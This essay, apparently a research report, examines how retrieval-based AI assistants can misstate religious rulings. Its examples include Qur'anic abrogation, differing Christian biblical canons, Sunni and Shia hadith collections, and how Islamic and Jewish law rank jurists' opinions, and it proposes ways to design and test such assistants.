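The Qur'an deals with wine in stages. Verse 2:219 says that wine and gambling contain great sin and some benefit for people, but that the sin is greater. Verse 4:43 tells believers not to approach prayer while drunk, until they know what they are saying. Verses 5:90–91 call wine the work of Satan, command believers to avoid it, and ask whether they will now stop.

The order of the three passages comes from a report in both Abu Dawud and al-Tirmidhi. Umar kept asking God for a clear ruling on wine, and someone recited each passage to him as it was revealed. He answered "We have stopped" only after the third. Commentators add that once the second had been revealed, some people drank after the night prayer so that they would be sober by dawn.

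A user might ask an assistant whether wine with dinner is allowed for someone who will be sober by the next prayer. A search could easily rank 4:43 first, since its subject is drunkenness at prayer. If the model is given only that verse, it may answer, "The Qur'an tells Muslims not to pray while drunk (4:43)." This answer passes an attribution check because the verse exists and the answer reports it accurately. But the user will probably conclude that the wine is allowed, when Islamic law forbids it.

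A strict checker would flag the answer if the model added "so drinking at other times is permitted", because the verse contains no such permission. The shorter answer would pass, because its fault is an omission.

Current general models are unlikely to make this mistake, because Islam's prohibition of alcohol appears often in their training data. The risk is probably greater with obscure rulings, where a model has little to rely on besides the retrieved passage.

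Quran 4:43 should stay in the assistant's library because only its apparent tolerance of drinking at times other than prayer has lapsed. Its ban on praying while drunk still applies, as does its permission for sick people and travellers who have no water to purify themselves with clean earth.

### The widow's year

Jurists agree on the law about wine, even if they describe the change between the verses differently, but they do not fully agree about two verses on widows. Under 2:240, husbands are to leave their widows a year's maintenance and residence, and nobody is to blame if a widow chooses to move out. Under 2:234, widows are to wait four months and ten days before they may remarry.

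Most jurists hold that 2:234 replaced 2:240. Kamali treats this as settled law, but classes it as an implicit abrogation because neither verse mentions the other. He also notes that 2:234 does not mention maintenance or residence, so the two verses could be about different things.

Al Hakam, a magazine of the Ahmadiyya community, argues that verses 2:234 and 2:240 of the Qur'an are compatible. The community rejects abrogation within the Qur'an, and most other Muslims regard the community as outside Islam. The magazine reads 2:234 as restricting when a widow may remarry, and 2:240 as recommending a kindness to her from her husband's heirs. It also argues that 2:234 comes first in the Qur'an's arrangement and, citing reports in al-Bukhari's collection, that it was revealed first.

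The argument from subject matter is good, and Kamali's own doubts support it. The argument from the arrangement is weak because the Qur'an is not in chronological order. The magazine also cites reports from Mujahid and Ibn al-Zubayr. Mujahid does put the shorter period first, but in al-Bukhari's version of the other report, Ibn al-Zubayr asks the caliph Uthman why he is keeping 2:240 in the Qur'an when another verse has abrogated it. Uthman replies that he will not move anything from its place.

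The disagreement affects questions about a widow's housing more than questions about her remarriage. Both sides let her remarry after four months and ten days (jurists apply a different rule if she is pregnant), so an assistant that cites 2:240 and tells her to wait a year is wrong either way. If she asks whether she can stay in her late husband's house for the year, the verse is relevant, but the answer should mention that most jurists no longer consider it binding.

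### Five hundred verses, or five, or none

Scholars' lists of abrogated verses differ widely in length. Al Hakam gives about 42 verses for al-Zuhri in the eighth century, 138 for al-Nahhas in the tenth and 238 for Ibn Salama in the eleventh. Al-Suyuti later cut the number to about 20 (Kamali counts 21), and Shah Wali Allah, an eighteenth-century scholar from Delhi, cut it to five.

Much of the difference in how many verses scholars count as abrogated comes from how they define abrogation. *Abrogation in the Quran* (2010), a translation from Shah Wali Allah's handbook on interpretation, explains that the first generations of Muslims used the word for almost any adjustment, including an exception, a restriction or the end of a pagan custom. Some commentators counted five hundred abrogated verses in this broad sense, and Shah Wali Allah thought the list could be extended almost without limit.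 Later scholars used the term only for rulings that no longer apply.

Two scholars can therefore disagree about whether a verse is abrogated but agree about the law. Qur'an 24:4 prescribes eighty lashes for anyone who accuses a chaste woman of adultery without four witnesses, while 24:6 lets a husband who accuses his wife swear oaths instead. Kamali calls this partial abrogation, but one could just as well call it an exception. A database that copied every early use of the word "abrogated" would mark many verses as cancelled when they had only been narrowed.

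Other differences are substantial. According to Al Hakam, Ibn Salama attributed nearly half of his 238 cases of abrogation to the "sword verse" about fighting unbelievers. The magazine also reports a claim that this verse cancelled 124 others, including those on forgiving enemies and on there being no compulsion in religion. Al-Suyuti's list of about twenty abrogated verses could include only a fraction of these. A chatbot that cites the Qur'an in support of religious tolerance may therefore cite a verse that one medieval authority considered repealed and another considered in force.

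Sources differ even on the shortest list, Shah Wali Allah's five abrogated verses. The version in the editors' note to *Abrogation in the Quran* includes 73:1, on praying at night, but not 2:240. Al Hakam's version includes 2:240 and explains that Shah Wali Allah did not count the verse on night prayer. The two also disagree about a pair of verses on the Prophet's marriages, with 33:52 replacing 33:50 in the note and the reverse in the magazine. Neither version contains 2:219 or 4:43, so a program that warned users only about the five verses in either version would miss the wine case. The note also quotes a view that Shah Wali Allah privately thought no verse was abrogated and kept five to persuade his readers gradually.

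Abu Muslim al-Isfahani openly argued in the tenth century that no verse of the Qur'an is abrogated. In 2:106, the verse most scholars cite for abrogation, God promises to replace an *ayah* only with one as good or better. The word can mean a verse or a sign, and al-Isfahani took it to mean a miracle, so that God was promising greater miracles to later prophets. He also argued that abrogating a verse would falsify it, which the Qur'an rules out (41:42). Defenders of abrogation reply that suspending a verse's ruling does not make its words false.

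Several modern writers also reject or rework the doctrine. Auda (2004), in *A Critique of Abrogation of Rulings*, argues that scholars introduced it after the Prophet's time to explain texts that seemed to conflict, and that the "abrogated rulings" were pre-Islamic customs. *Without Naskh* (2023) compares his theory with four others, including that of Mahmoud Muhammad Taha, a Sudanese reformer who wanted the earlier Meccan verses to prevail over the later ones from Medina. Taha's proposal would change much of the law, while Auda's historical argument about the theory of abrogation would not lift the ban on wine.

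### Temporary marriage

Sunni and Shia jurists agree that the Prophet once permitted temporary marriage (mut'a), in which a couple marry for a fixed period. They disagree about whether he withdrew the permission.

Sunni jurists hold that the Prophet banned temporary marriage (mut'a). A report in al-Bukhari's and Muslim's collections dates the ban to the battle of Khaybar in 628, and another in Muslim's dates it to the conquest of Mecca two years later. Kamali's summary dates it to the Prophet's migration to Medina, which is hard to reconcile with either report. Some Sunni scholars explain the conflict between the reports by supposing that the Prophet banned the practice, allowed it again and then banned it permanently.

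Jurists of the Twelver school, the largest branch of Shia Islam, still consider temporary marriage lawful. They read verse 4:24, about giving women their due for what men enjoy of them, as a permission that was never repealed. The Shia chapter *Abrogation in the Qur'an* defends this reading and argues more widely that verses people call abrogated are still in force. Shia writers also point out that a caliph could not abrogate a verse, and they cite a report in Muslim's own collection in which Jabir says that people contracted such marriages until the caliph Umar forbade them.

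Many Sunni commentators answer that 4:24 is about the dowry in ordinary marriage. If so, the permission for temporary marriage rested only on the Prophet's word, and a hadith was enough to end it. If the Shia reading is right and the verse permits temporary marriage, the Sunni case depends on hadith being able to repeal a verse. Al-Shafi'i denied that it can, and on the view Kamali prefers, repeal takes more than an isolated report.

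A chatbot that calls temporary marriage "abrogated" is correct for a Sunni user and wrong for a Twelver Shia one. Marking Quran 4:24 as "in force" in the library would make the answer wrong for the Sunni user instead.

### Why similarity search misses abrogation

Many search systems convert each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages about similar things have similar numbers. They convert the question in the same way and return the passages whose numbers are closest. This works well for finding a topic, but an abrogated text and its replacement are almost always about the same topic, so the search may return either one.

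The widow verses are an extreme case, since both begin with the same words about men who die and leave wives. A small change in the wording of the user's question could decide which verse is ranked first. Returning both would help, but a model given them in the Qur'an's order might mistake 2:240 for the later rule, because it comes after 2:234. Fetching a few verses on either side would not help with wine, because those passages are in three different chapters.

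*Quranic Conversations* (2023) tested a semantic search tool for the Qur'an using relevance scores. Its researchers gave high scores to verses that used the word "money" and offered direct financial guidance. They gave two other verses medium scores, partly because the word "fight" appeared in them only once. This is a reasonable way to score relevance, but medieval scholars claimed more abrogations among verses on fighting than on any other subject, and the scores do not show which verse prevails.

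Checking quotations doesn't solve the problem either. *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Qatari assistant looks up verses and returns them word for word. This protects users from misquotation, but an answer could still quote 4:43 accurately without mentioning its abrogation.

### Linking the texts

An assistant could do better if its library linked each earlier text to the text that scholars say replaced it. The links would have to record whose opinion they express:

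| Earlier text | Text cited as replacing it | Ruling affected | Who holds that it lapsed | Who disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:43 | 5:90–91 | Drinking outside prayer times | Jurists generally | Some dispute only the word "abrogated" |
| 2:240 | 2:234 | A widow's year of maintenance and residence | Most jurists | Al-Isfahani, Al Hakam |
| 2:180 | 4:11, or a hadith against bequests to heirs | Bequests to parents and other heirs | Most jurists | Al Hakam |
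| 4:24, on the Shia reading | Hadith about Khaybar or Mecca | Temporary marriage | Sunni jurists | Twelver Shia jurists |

When a search returned 4:43, the program would follow the link and also give the model 5:90–91. For 4:24, it would supply both positions and name who holds each. Fanar-Sadiq already does something like this for inheritance. Where schools dispute a case, its calculator shows the Hanafi and majority divisions side by side.

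The link should attach to a ruling and not to a whole verse, or users would lose the travellers' rule in 4:43. It should also cite a work and page, because there are two versions of Shah Wali Allah's list of five abrogated verses. On the bequest verse, for example, Kamali writes in one passage that 4:11 replaced it and in another that scholars generally agree that only the hadith did. Al Hakam's verse numbers run one higher than those in most editions, so its 2:241 is the usual 2:240, and a program that matched numbers alone would link the wrong verses.

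### Tests of models on abrogation

A search found no published tests of how models handle abrogation, so there is no failure rate to report. Large Islamic benchmarks may include a few questions about it, but an overall score would not show how models did on those questions.

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It tested nine models on 718 items from 38 legal texts and seven schools of law, and the best model answered 67.65% correctly. When an item contained a false assumption, six of the nine models accepted it more than 40% of the time, and the worst did so in 86.27% of cases. A widow who asks how to observe her year of waiting makes this kind of false assumption. But the benchmark tested what models knew without retrieval, so its results do not show what a model does when a search returns an abrogated verse.

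A direct test could ask each question three times: with no passage, with only the earlier text, and with both texts. If a model answers correctly with no passage but changes its answer when given only 2:240, retrieval has misled it. Contested cases would need different scoring. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 3,810 questions, each with a single reference answer, a format poorly suited to questions about temporary marriage. Fair scoring would credit answers that state who holds that the permission lapsed and who holds that it did not.

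## Which books count as scripture, and for whom

Sunni and Shia jurists who argue about temporary marriage read the same Qur'an but rely on different collections of hadith. Christians disagree even about which books make up the Bible. A source can therefore be genuine and in force but have no authority for the person asking, because that person's community never accepted the book.

Whether a book is canonical depends on the religious community, so the question "Is 2 Maccabees scripture?" can't be answered without naming a church. A library that records only "canonical: yes" for a book omits which communities accept it.

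### Four Christian Bibles

Bible Gateway's *The Ethiopian Bible Explained* compares the sizes of the main Christian Bibles. All of them contain the 66 books of the Protestant Bible. Catholic and Eastern Orthodox Bibles add books from the Septuagint, the ancient Greek translation of the Hebrew scriptures. Protestants usually call these additions the Apocrypha, and Catholics call them deuterocanonical. The Ethiopian Orthodox Church accepts most of these additions, as well as several books that no other large church accepts.

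| | Most Protestants | Catholics | Eastern Orthodox | Ethiopian Orthodox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of books | 66 | 73 | About 76 | 81 |
| Tobit | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 Maccabees (the Greek book) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Enoch | No | No | No | Yes |
| Gospel of Thomas | No | No | No | No |

A "yes" in this table can mean different things. The Orthodox Church in America's *Canon of Scripture* calls the additional Greek books fully part of the Old Testament. *Greek Additions to the Old Testament (Apocrypha)*, from one of its parishes, St. Herman's OCA, agrees that they are canonical but adds that the church does not use them as primary sources for its dogmas. Munteanu's *Canoniques, non-canoniques ou bons à lire* describes a debate among Orthodox Christians over whether to call them canonical. Wanger finds that the Ethiopian church, by contrast, regards every book in its Bible as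 equally inspired.

Sources also differ on which books belong to the Ethiopian canon. The Ethiopian Orthodox Church's *The Bible* lists 46 books in the Old Testament and 35 in the New, including eight works on church order and related matters that other churches leave out. But Cowley (1974), in *The Biblical Canon Of The Ethiopian Orthodox Church Today*, found that the large Bibles printed on the emperor's orders follow a different list, with 54 books in the Old Testament and the usual 27 in the New. Both lists add up to 81, so a program could not tell them apart by the total. Cowley thought Ethiopians might come to treat the extra books of the longer New Testament more as commentary than as scripture.

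Bible Gateway reports that no complete English edition of the Ethiopian Bible exists, so an assistant's developers could not solve this by buying one. Online sellers still advertise "complete Ethiopian Bibles", including one that they say contains all the apocryphal books, with commentary, in 81 pages.

### Judas Maccabeus prays for the dead

The Second Book of Maccabees describes a Jewish revolt in the second century BC. In chapter 12, the rebel leader, Judas Maccabeus, goes to bury soldiers killed in battle and finds forbidden amulets under their tunics. He and his men pray that God will blot out the sin. Judas then collects two thousand silver drachmas for a sacrifice in Jerusalem, and the author praises him for having the resurrection in mind.

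If a user asks whether Christians should pray for the dead, a chatbot might say yes and cite 2 Maccabees 12. That citation suits a Catholic user, because the *Catechism of the Catholic Church* quotes verse 46 as "Sacred Scripture" when it explains prayer for the dead and purgatory, the purification that some souls undergo after death.

Even for a Catholic, the passage supports less than a chatbot might claim. In a note to the USCCB's *2 Maccabees*, the American bishops call the belief it expresses similar to purgatory but not quite the same. They also think Judas probably meant his offering to protect the living from punishment, and the book's author gave it the wider meaning. According to the Catechism, the Church formulated the doctrine at the councils of Florence and Trent. An answer that cites only 2 Maccabees for purgatory therefore gives the doctrine incomplete support, and some readers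 may not accept the book as scripture.

For most Protestants, 2 Maccabees cannot settle the question. The Anglican Church of Canada's *Articles of Religion*, which date from the English Reformation, take a middle position. Under Article VI, the church reads 2 Maccabees and similar books "for example of life and instruction of manners" but does not use them to establish doctrine. An Anglican preacher could hold up Judas's concern for his men as an example without deriving a doctrine from it.

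Catholic writers have sometimes accused Protestants of rejecting 2 Maccabees because it contradicts them. A note in the Haydock Commentary, an old Catholic Bible commentary, describes the verse as so clear that opponents find it best to deny that the book is canonical. Martin Luther's response to the passage in a 1519 debate about purgatory gives the accusation some support, since he answered it in that way. But the objection is older than Luther. Article VI credits the distinction between the two groups of books to Jerome, who worked more than a thousand years earlier, and the Jewish Bible also excludes 2 Maccabees.

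A historian can cite the chapter without deciding whether it is scripture. The bishops call it the earliest statement that prayers and sacrifices help the dead, and a Protestant can accept it as evidence that one ancient Jewish author approved of such prayers. Citing it to show that the Bible teaches prayer for the dead requires accepting the book as scripture.

### The same reference in another Bible

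The same book and verse number can point to different words in different translations. Bible Hub shows two Catholic translations of 2 Maccabees 12:46 side by side. The Douay-Rheims verse includes the phrase "a holy and wholesome thought to pray for the dead". In the New American Bible, verse 46 covers only Judas's atonement for the dead, and the "holy and pious thought" appears in verse 45. An attribution check using the New American Bible could therefore reject an accurate quotation from the Douay-Rheims.

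The Ethiopian Bible can cause a worse mistake. English writers often call three of its books 1, 2 and 3 Maccabees, but Cowley explains that these are different works from the Greek ones. The second has 21 chapters and tells of a king of Moab who makes war on Israel, repents and teaches God's law. Because it has a chapter 12, a program looking up 2 Maccabees 12 could retrieve text from the wrong book without detecting the error. Ethiopian Christians can still pray for the dead, and their church's list of service books includes a prayer book for that purpose, but a chatbot would need to cite a different source for them.

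### Thomas and Enoch

The Gospel of Thomas is a collection of 114 sayings attributed to Jesus. It survives complete only in a Coptic manuscript that farmers found in Egypt in 1945. No major church accepts it as scripture, so an assistant would be wrong to introduce a line from it with "Christianity teaches", whatever the user's church.

Historians also cite the book as evidence of what some early Christians believed, though they disagree about whether any of its sayings go back to Jesus independently of the biblical gospels. A spiritual reader may find it moving. Many of its sayings, including the parable of the mustard seed, have parallels in the New Testament. If a question about doctrine calls for that parable, the assistant can cite Mark's version instead.

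The book of Enoch is scripture for Ethiopian Orthodox Christians because their church accepts it. Most churches never accepted that Jude's quotation of Enoch in the New Testament makes the book scripture, though a model might make that inference. Paul also quotes Greek poets in the New Testament, and nobody treats their works as canonical.

### Sunni and Shia collections

Sunni Muslims recognise six main collections of hadith, those of al-Bukhari, Muslim, Abu Dawud, al-Tirmidhi, al-Nasa'i and Ibn Majah. Scholars long disagreed about the sixth. Ibn al-Qaysarani, who called the China saying a forgery, was apparently the first to include Ibn Majah's collection, while others preferred Malik's *Muwatta*.

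Twelver Shia Muslims have four main hadith collections: al-Kulayni's *al-Kafi*, Ibn Babawayh's *Man la yahduruhu al-faqih*, and al-Tusi's *Tahdhib al-ahkam* and *al-Istibsar*. These contain many sayings of the twelve Imams, whom Twelvers regard as the Prophet's rightful successors and as free from error. The first was Ali, the Prophet's cousin and son-in-law, and the other eleven descended from Ali and the Prophet's daughter Fatima. For a Twelver, a saying of the sixth Imam, Ja'far al-Sadiq, can establish a rule. Sunnis respect him as a scholar but do not give his words that authority.

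Reports in the same canonical collection can differ in grade. The hadith of Mu'adh appears in two of the six Sunni books, and al-Tirmidhi criticised its chain in the book where he recorded it. Among Twelver Shia, the Akhbari school held that reports in the four books are reliable as a body, while the Usuli school, which prevailed, examines them one by one and considers many of those in *al-Kafi* weak. A citation to *al-Kafi* shows a Shia user where a report comes from, but most Shia jurists would still want to know its grade.

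Citing a collection also does not mean that the writer accepts it. Shia writers quote Sahih Muslim on temporary marriage because their Sunni opponents trust it. A model that treats the quotation as evidence that Shia Muslims consider the book binding would misrepresent the argument.

### Accepted and irregular readings of the Qur'an

Muslims share the Qur'an but recite it in several accepted readings, which differ mostly in vowels and small details of wording. Ibn Mujahid selected seven in the tenth century, and later scholars settled on ten. They generally accepted a reading only if it fit the consonants of the copies that the caliph Uthman distributed, was correct Arabic, and had a reliable chain of transmission. Scholars call a reading that fails any of these conditions irregular.

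In the reading that most printed copies of the Qur'an follow, verse 1:4 calls God "Master of the Day of Judgement". The Warsh reading, common in North and West Africa, calls him "King" of that day. Both readings are accepted, so an attribution check that used only the first could wrongly flag a Moroccan's quotation as a misquotation. Warsh copies may also number the verses differently, and usually divide chapter 2 into 285 verses instead of 286.

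Irregular readings can affect the law. Verse 5:89 sets a three-day fast for someone who breaks an oath and cannot afford the other penalties. Ibn Mas'ud, a companion of the Prophet, reportedly read "three consecutive days". Hanafi jurists require consecutive days partly because of this reading, while the prevailing Shafi'i view does not. Shia writers cite a reading of 4:24, credited to the companions Ubayy and Ibn Abbas, that adds "for a fixed term" and so appears to describe temporary marriage.

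An assistant can mention both readings if it names the companions who reportedly used them. But if it quotes "three consecutive days" as the text of the Qur'an, it presents an irregular reading as an accepted one.

### How Buddhists test a saying

Theravada Buddhists, who live mainly in Sri Lanka and Southeast Asia, base their teaching on the Pali canon, a large collection of discourses, monastic rules and analytical works. Mahayana Buddhists in East Asia and Tibet also accept many other sutras (scriptures in the form of discourses), such as the Lotus Sutra. Theravada Buddhists traditionally do not regard these as the Buddha's words. An answer that introduces a line from the Lotus Sutra with "the Buddha taught" therefore raises much the same difficulty as one that introduces a line from 2 Maccabees with "the Bible teaches".

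Whether a late date disqualifies a text as scripture depends on the tradition. *The Xeno Sutra* (2025), a study of a sutra-like text that a language model wrote, cites a definition of a sutra as any text said to contain the Buddha's words or teaching. It also notes that scholars and practitioners widely accept that many sutras were composed after the Buddha's time. A hadith critic would reject a report found to have been composed centuries after Muhammad, but many Mahayana Buddhists accept a late date for a sutra and still treat it as scripture. The study examines whether a Buddhist could find its artificial sutra meaningful, and does not claim that the text is scripture.

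The Pali canon contains its own test for authentic teachings, the four "great references". In the *Mahaparinibbana Sutta*, the Buddha imagines a monk who attributes a teaching to the Buddha himself, a community with its elders, a group of learned elders, or a single learned elder. In each case, he says, the monk's listeners should neither welcome nor dismiss the teaching at once. They should compare its words with the discourses and the monastic rules, keep it if it fits, and reject it as misunderstood if it does not.

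The Buddhist test compares a teaching with the canon, however prestigious its source, whereas a hadith critic starts with the people who transmitted a report. The test is good for detecting false doctrine but less so for false quotations. A popular saying, usually credited to the Buddha, compares holding on to anger with picking up a hot coal to throw at someone. Its closest known source is the *Visuddhimagga*, a manual by the fifth-century commentator Buddhaghosa. The saying fits what the discourses teach about anger, so it would probably pass the test, even though the Buddha is not known to have said it. The result also depends on the reader's canon, since a Mahayana Buddhist can compare a saying with sutras that a Theravada Buddhist does not accept.

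### What the tests and libraries cover

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether models can identify which books belong to which Bible, recognise apocrypha, or spot sayings wrongly credited to Jesus or the Buddha. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) audits models' translations from Pali, but a model could translate a discourse perfectly and still be wrong about who accepts it as scripture.

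The closest measurement is a task in *IslamicMMLU* that asks models to name the collection a hadith comes from, on which the best models made few mistakes. All the answer options, right and wrong, were among the six Sunni books, so a model could get full marks without knowing the Shia collection *al-Kafi*. The paper's introduction to hadith names all six books but says only that Shia Muslims "use other books". The paper acknowledges that the whole benchmark is limited to Sunni Islam, which by its estimate excludes about 15% of the world's Muslims, and lists Shia law as a planned addition.

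Better answers to Shia users won't raise a model's score on this benchmark, and a developer relying on it would not notice if those answers got worse. The benchmark doesn't show that models favour Sunni books when a user's tradition is unknown. That would be simple to test by asking the same question as a Sunni user, as a Shia user and without stating a tradition, but no results seem to exist.

*Rezwan* (Asgari-Bidhendi, Ghaseminia and colleagues, 2025) describes a hadith collection that a team in Tehran built with language models from *Maktabat Ahl al-Bayt*, a digital library named after the Prophet's family. The team chose this library over three others partly because it covers both Sunni and Shia works. They define hadith as the sayings of the Prophet and the words of the Imams, so a search for "hadith" in their collection could return a saying of the Imam Ja'far al-Sadiq that a Sunni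 user would not expect under that name.

The paper gives the collection's size variously as 1.2, 1.5 and 2.3 million narrations. Each entry has a page and source reference, translations into twelve languages, a summary and subject labels. The paper does not list a grade or the communities that accept the report among its additions. Six experts scored a sample of 1,213 entries on matters such as translation, summaries and the separation of chain from text, and gave an average of 8.46 out of 10. They also found that 15.25% of the sample was not hadith. An assistant could use the source references to work out which community an entry belongs to, but its developers would have to add that information.

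### When the tradition is unknown

The relevant tradition is the one the question is about, which may not be the user's own. A Protestant who asks why Catholics pray for the dead should hear about 2 Maccabees. The wording often shows which tradition is meant, as when someone asks what *al-Kafi* says about fasting. When it doesn't, an assistant has three options.

The model can ask which religious tradition the user follows. This is the safest choice when communities give conflicting instructions and the user is about to follow one of them, such as when they ask whether a temporary marriage is valid. But asking delays the answer, and some users will not want to tell a company their religion. Others have no tradition or are asking for someone else.

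A model can assume by default that its users belong to a particular religious community. This gives short answers that suit most users if the developer guesses well, but the errors affect minorities, who may not realise that the answer came from another community's books. Telling users about the default reduces the harm. Ansari's developers, for instance, describe it as a Sunni assistant, so a Shia user at least has a warning.

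A model can instead state a book's status for each community. For a question about prayer for the dead, it might write: "Catholics and Eastern Orthodox Christians accept 2 Maccabees, which praises prayer for the dead, but most Protestants do not count it as scripture." This takes one sentence and reveals nothing about the user. The method becomes clumsy when an answer cites ten sources or the communities have many internal divisions, and a user who wanted practical advice may not get any.

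For most questions about canon, it seems best for an assistant to start by stating which communities accept the book as scripture, because there are few of them and the difference is easy to explain. The assistant can save questions about the user's tradition for cases where the answer would change what the person does. For a line from the Gospel of Thomas, it only needs to note that no major church accepts the book.

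## Majority, minority and school positions in religious law

Jurists who accept the same books can draw different rules from them. Neither Sunni Islam nor Judaism has an office like the papacy that can settle such disputes for everyone, so both developed ways of ranking jurists' opinions. A chatbot that ignores these rankings can quote a famous jurist accurately and still mislead the user, because the jurist's own school may not follow him on that point.

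### How an opinion gains rank in Islamic law

Consensus (ijma) ranks highest. Classical theory defines it as the agreement of all qualified jurists in a given generation after the Prophet's death, and most jurists treat it as binding. Nobody disputes, for instance, that the five daily prayers are obligatory. Consensus on finer points is hard to prove. Ahmad ibn Hanbal reportedly called anyone who claims consensus a liar, since people may have disagreed without the claimant knowing.

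Where there is no consensus, most Sunni Muslims have traditionally followed one of the four schools of law. The schools recognise one another as legitimate, so a Maliki does not think a Hanafi who follows a different rule is doing wrong. A ruling all four agree on has great weight, though jurists outside the schools may have dissented.

Each school also has to choose among the opinions of its own jurists. Shafi'is call the chosen opinion "relied-upon" (mu'tamad), and Malikis usually look for the "well-known" one (mashhur). The chosen opinion isn't always the founder's. Abu Hanifa held that sharecropping contracts are invalid, but his students Abu Yusuf and al-Shaybani allowed them. The Hanafi school followed the students, partly because farmers needed the contracts. Al-Shafi'i changed his mind on many questions after he moved to Egypt, and his followers generally prefer the later opinions.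 An answer that accurately cites either founder may therefore still misstate his school's rule.

Legal books also record opinions that a school decided not to follow. One of the best known concerns a husband who divorces his wife three times in a single sitting. All four Sunni schools count this as three divorces, which ends the marriage at once. The couple cannot remarry unless she first marries another man and that marriage ends. Ibn Taymiyya, a Hanbali, counted it as one divorce, so the husband could take her back during her waiting period. His view is not the Hanbali rule, but Egypt wrote it into law in 1929 and several other countries did the same. An Egyptian who asks whether she is still married needs to know the statute as well as the schools' positions.

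### Congregational prayer in the four schools

Among the sample questions in *IslamicMMLU* is one that asks for the Shafi'i position on praying the five daily prayers in a group. The right answer is "communal obligation", and the wrong options include the Maliki and Hanbali positions. The published example leaves out the Hanafi position, but the whole comparison looks roughly like this for men, to whom the stricter rulings apply:

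| School | Ruling | A man who prays at home alone without an excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | Emphasised sunna (a strongly recommended practice), or wajib according to many Hanafi jurists | Does wrong, at least if he makes a habit of it |
| Maliki | Emphasised sunna | Misses a strongly recommended act |
| Shafi'i | Communal obligation | Does not sin, provided enough others pray together publicly |
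| Hanbali | Individual obligation | Sins, although his prayer is valid |

The schools base these rulings on much the same hadith. In one, found in both al-Bukhari's and Muslim's collections, the Prophet says that prayer in a group is worth twenty-seven times as much as prayer alone. This suggests that praying alone has some value and so is not forbidden. In another, also in both collections, he says that he has thought of burning down the houses of men who stay away. Hanbalis take this as evidence of an obligation, while others point out that he never did it. Both reports are authentic, so their grades don't settle whether group prayer is obligatory. Grades also don't settle the dispute over the funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere.

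The word *wajib* also causes difficulty because Hanafis use it for a duty one rank below the strictest kind, whereas the other schools generally use it for the strictest kind itself. Atif and colleagues warn about this difference and acknowledge that their scoring did not account for it. A program that matched legal labels across the schools could wrongly treat a Hanafi rule and a Hanbali rule as the same.

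Shafi'is also disagreed among themselves. Al-Rafi'i, a leading Shafi'i of the early thirteenth century, considered group prayer an emphasised sunna. Al-Nawawi later abridged al-Rafi'i's work in a handbook that became a standard source for the school. He gave al-Rafi'i's view, then added a correction that begins "I say" and calls the prayer a communal obligation. The school followed al-Nawawi. A search tool that cuts books into short passages could return al-Rafi'i's view without the correction, and a model would then cite a standard Shafi'i handbook for an opinion that its author rejected a line or two later.

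### Three ways to misreport a ruling

A model can go wrong about the rank of an opinion in at least three ways:

- Wrong school: a Shafi'i asks about group prayer, and the model tells him that he sins each time he prays at home, which is the Hanbali rule.
- Minority view as the norm: the model tells a user that Islam counts a triple divorce as one, and cites Ibn Taymiyya.
- Disagreement reduced to one answer: a user asks whether group prayer is obligatory, and the model says yes without mentioning that the schools differ.

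These errors need different remedies. A model can avoid giving the wrong school's rule if it knows which school the user follows and has a reliable handbook for that school. To avoid presenting a minority view as the norm, it also has to know which opinions the school relies on, which may not include every opinion attributed to its founder. A model that knows every position can still reduce a disagreement to one answer.

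### Why the Mishnah records rejected opinions

Rabbis faced a similar problem when they compiled the Mishnah, the earliest major collection of rabbinic law, around the year 200. It often gives one named rabbi's view and then the majority's, which is normally the law. A passage in the tractate Eduyot (1:5) explains that the Mishnah includes the lone opinion because a later court may approve of it and rely on it. In the next passage, Rabbi Judah gives a different reason. If somebody claims to have received the lone opinion as a tradition, others can tell him whose opinion it was and that the majority rejected it.

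These two reasons are in tension, since one is to keep the rejected opinion available and the other is to stop people from mistaking it for the law. Both also apply to Islamic law. Egypt's legislators adopted Ibn Taymiyya's opinion, much as a later court could adopt a rejected opinion under Eduyot 1:5. Rabbi Judah's worry applies to chatbots, because a model whose training data often repeats a rejected opinion may present it as the rule. The Mishnah records the opinion with its author's name and the majority's disagreement, and a chatbot could do the same in a sentence.

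### Codes, glosses and later authorities

The question of whether Jews may eat rice at Passover shows how later books settle practice. The Torah forbids leavened grain during the festival. Yohanan ben Nuri, a second-century rabbi, held that rice is a grain that can become leaven, so he would have banned leavened rice. The Talmud, a compilation that discusses the Mishnah, rejects his opinion. It reports that Rav Huna recommended rice as a dish for the Passover meal, and Rav Ashi infers from this that nobody follows ben Nuri.

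In the sixteenth century Joseph Karo wrote the *Shulchan Aruch*, which became the most widely accepted code of Jewish law. He generally followed the majority among three earlier authorities, Isaac Alfasi, Maimonides and Asher ben Yehiel. He followed the Talmud in allowing rice at Passover. His code mainly suited Sephardi Jews, whose traditions come from Spain, North Africa and the Middle East. Moses Isserles of Kraków therefore added glosses with the customs of Ashkenazi Jews, whose traditions come from central and eastern Europe. In his gloss on this passage, Isserles notes that Ashkenazi Jews do not eat rice or legumes at Passover. The usual explanation is that people might confuse these foods with grain or that some grain might get mixed in, not that rice is itself a grain, as ben Nuri held.

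A chatbot that cites Karo to tell an Ashkenazi user that they may eat rice at Passover would quote the leading code correctly but give the wrong rule. Printed editions place Isserles's glosses inside Karo's text, so a program that separated them could easily lose the exception, much as it could lose al-Nawawi's correction. Even including the gloss may not be enough, because in 2015 the Conservative movement's law committee allowed Ashkenazi members to eat rice and legumes, while Orthodox Ashkenazi authorities generally keep the ban.

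Jewish law also has a rule that later authorities prevail over earlier ones, although the tradition usually considers earlier generations wiser. The argument for the rule is that later authorities knew the earlier opinions and had reasons to depart from them. Isserles therefore concluded that the rule does not apply when an earlier ruling comes to light that the later authorities had never seen, because they might have changed their minds if they had read it.

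The rule of following later authorities covers only recognised authorities who considered the earlier view, not every recent book or website, so a search tool that ranks the newest source first would misapply it. Some Sephardi rabbis also limit the rule. Ovadia Yosef, the best-known Sephardi authority of the twentieth century, argued that Sephardi Jews in Israel should follow Karo even where many later rabbis disagreed with Karo.

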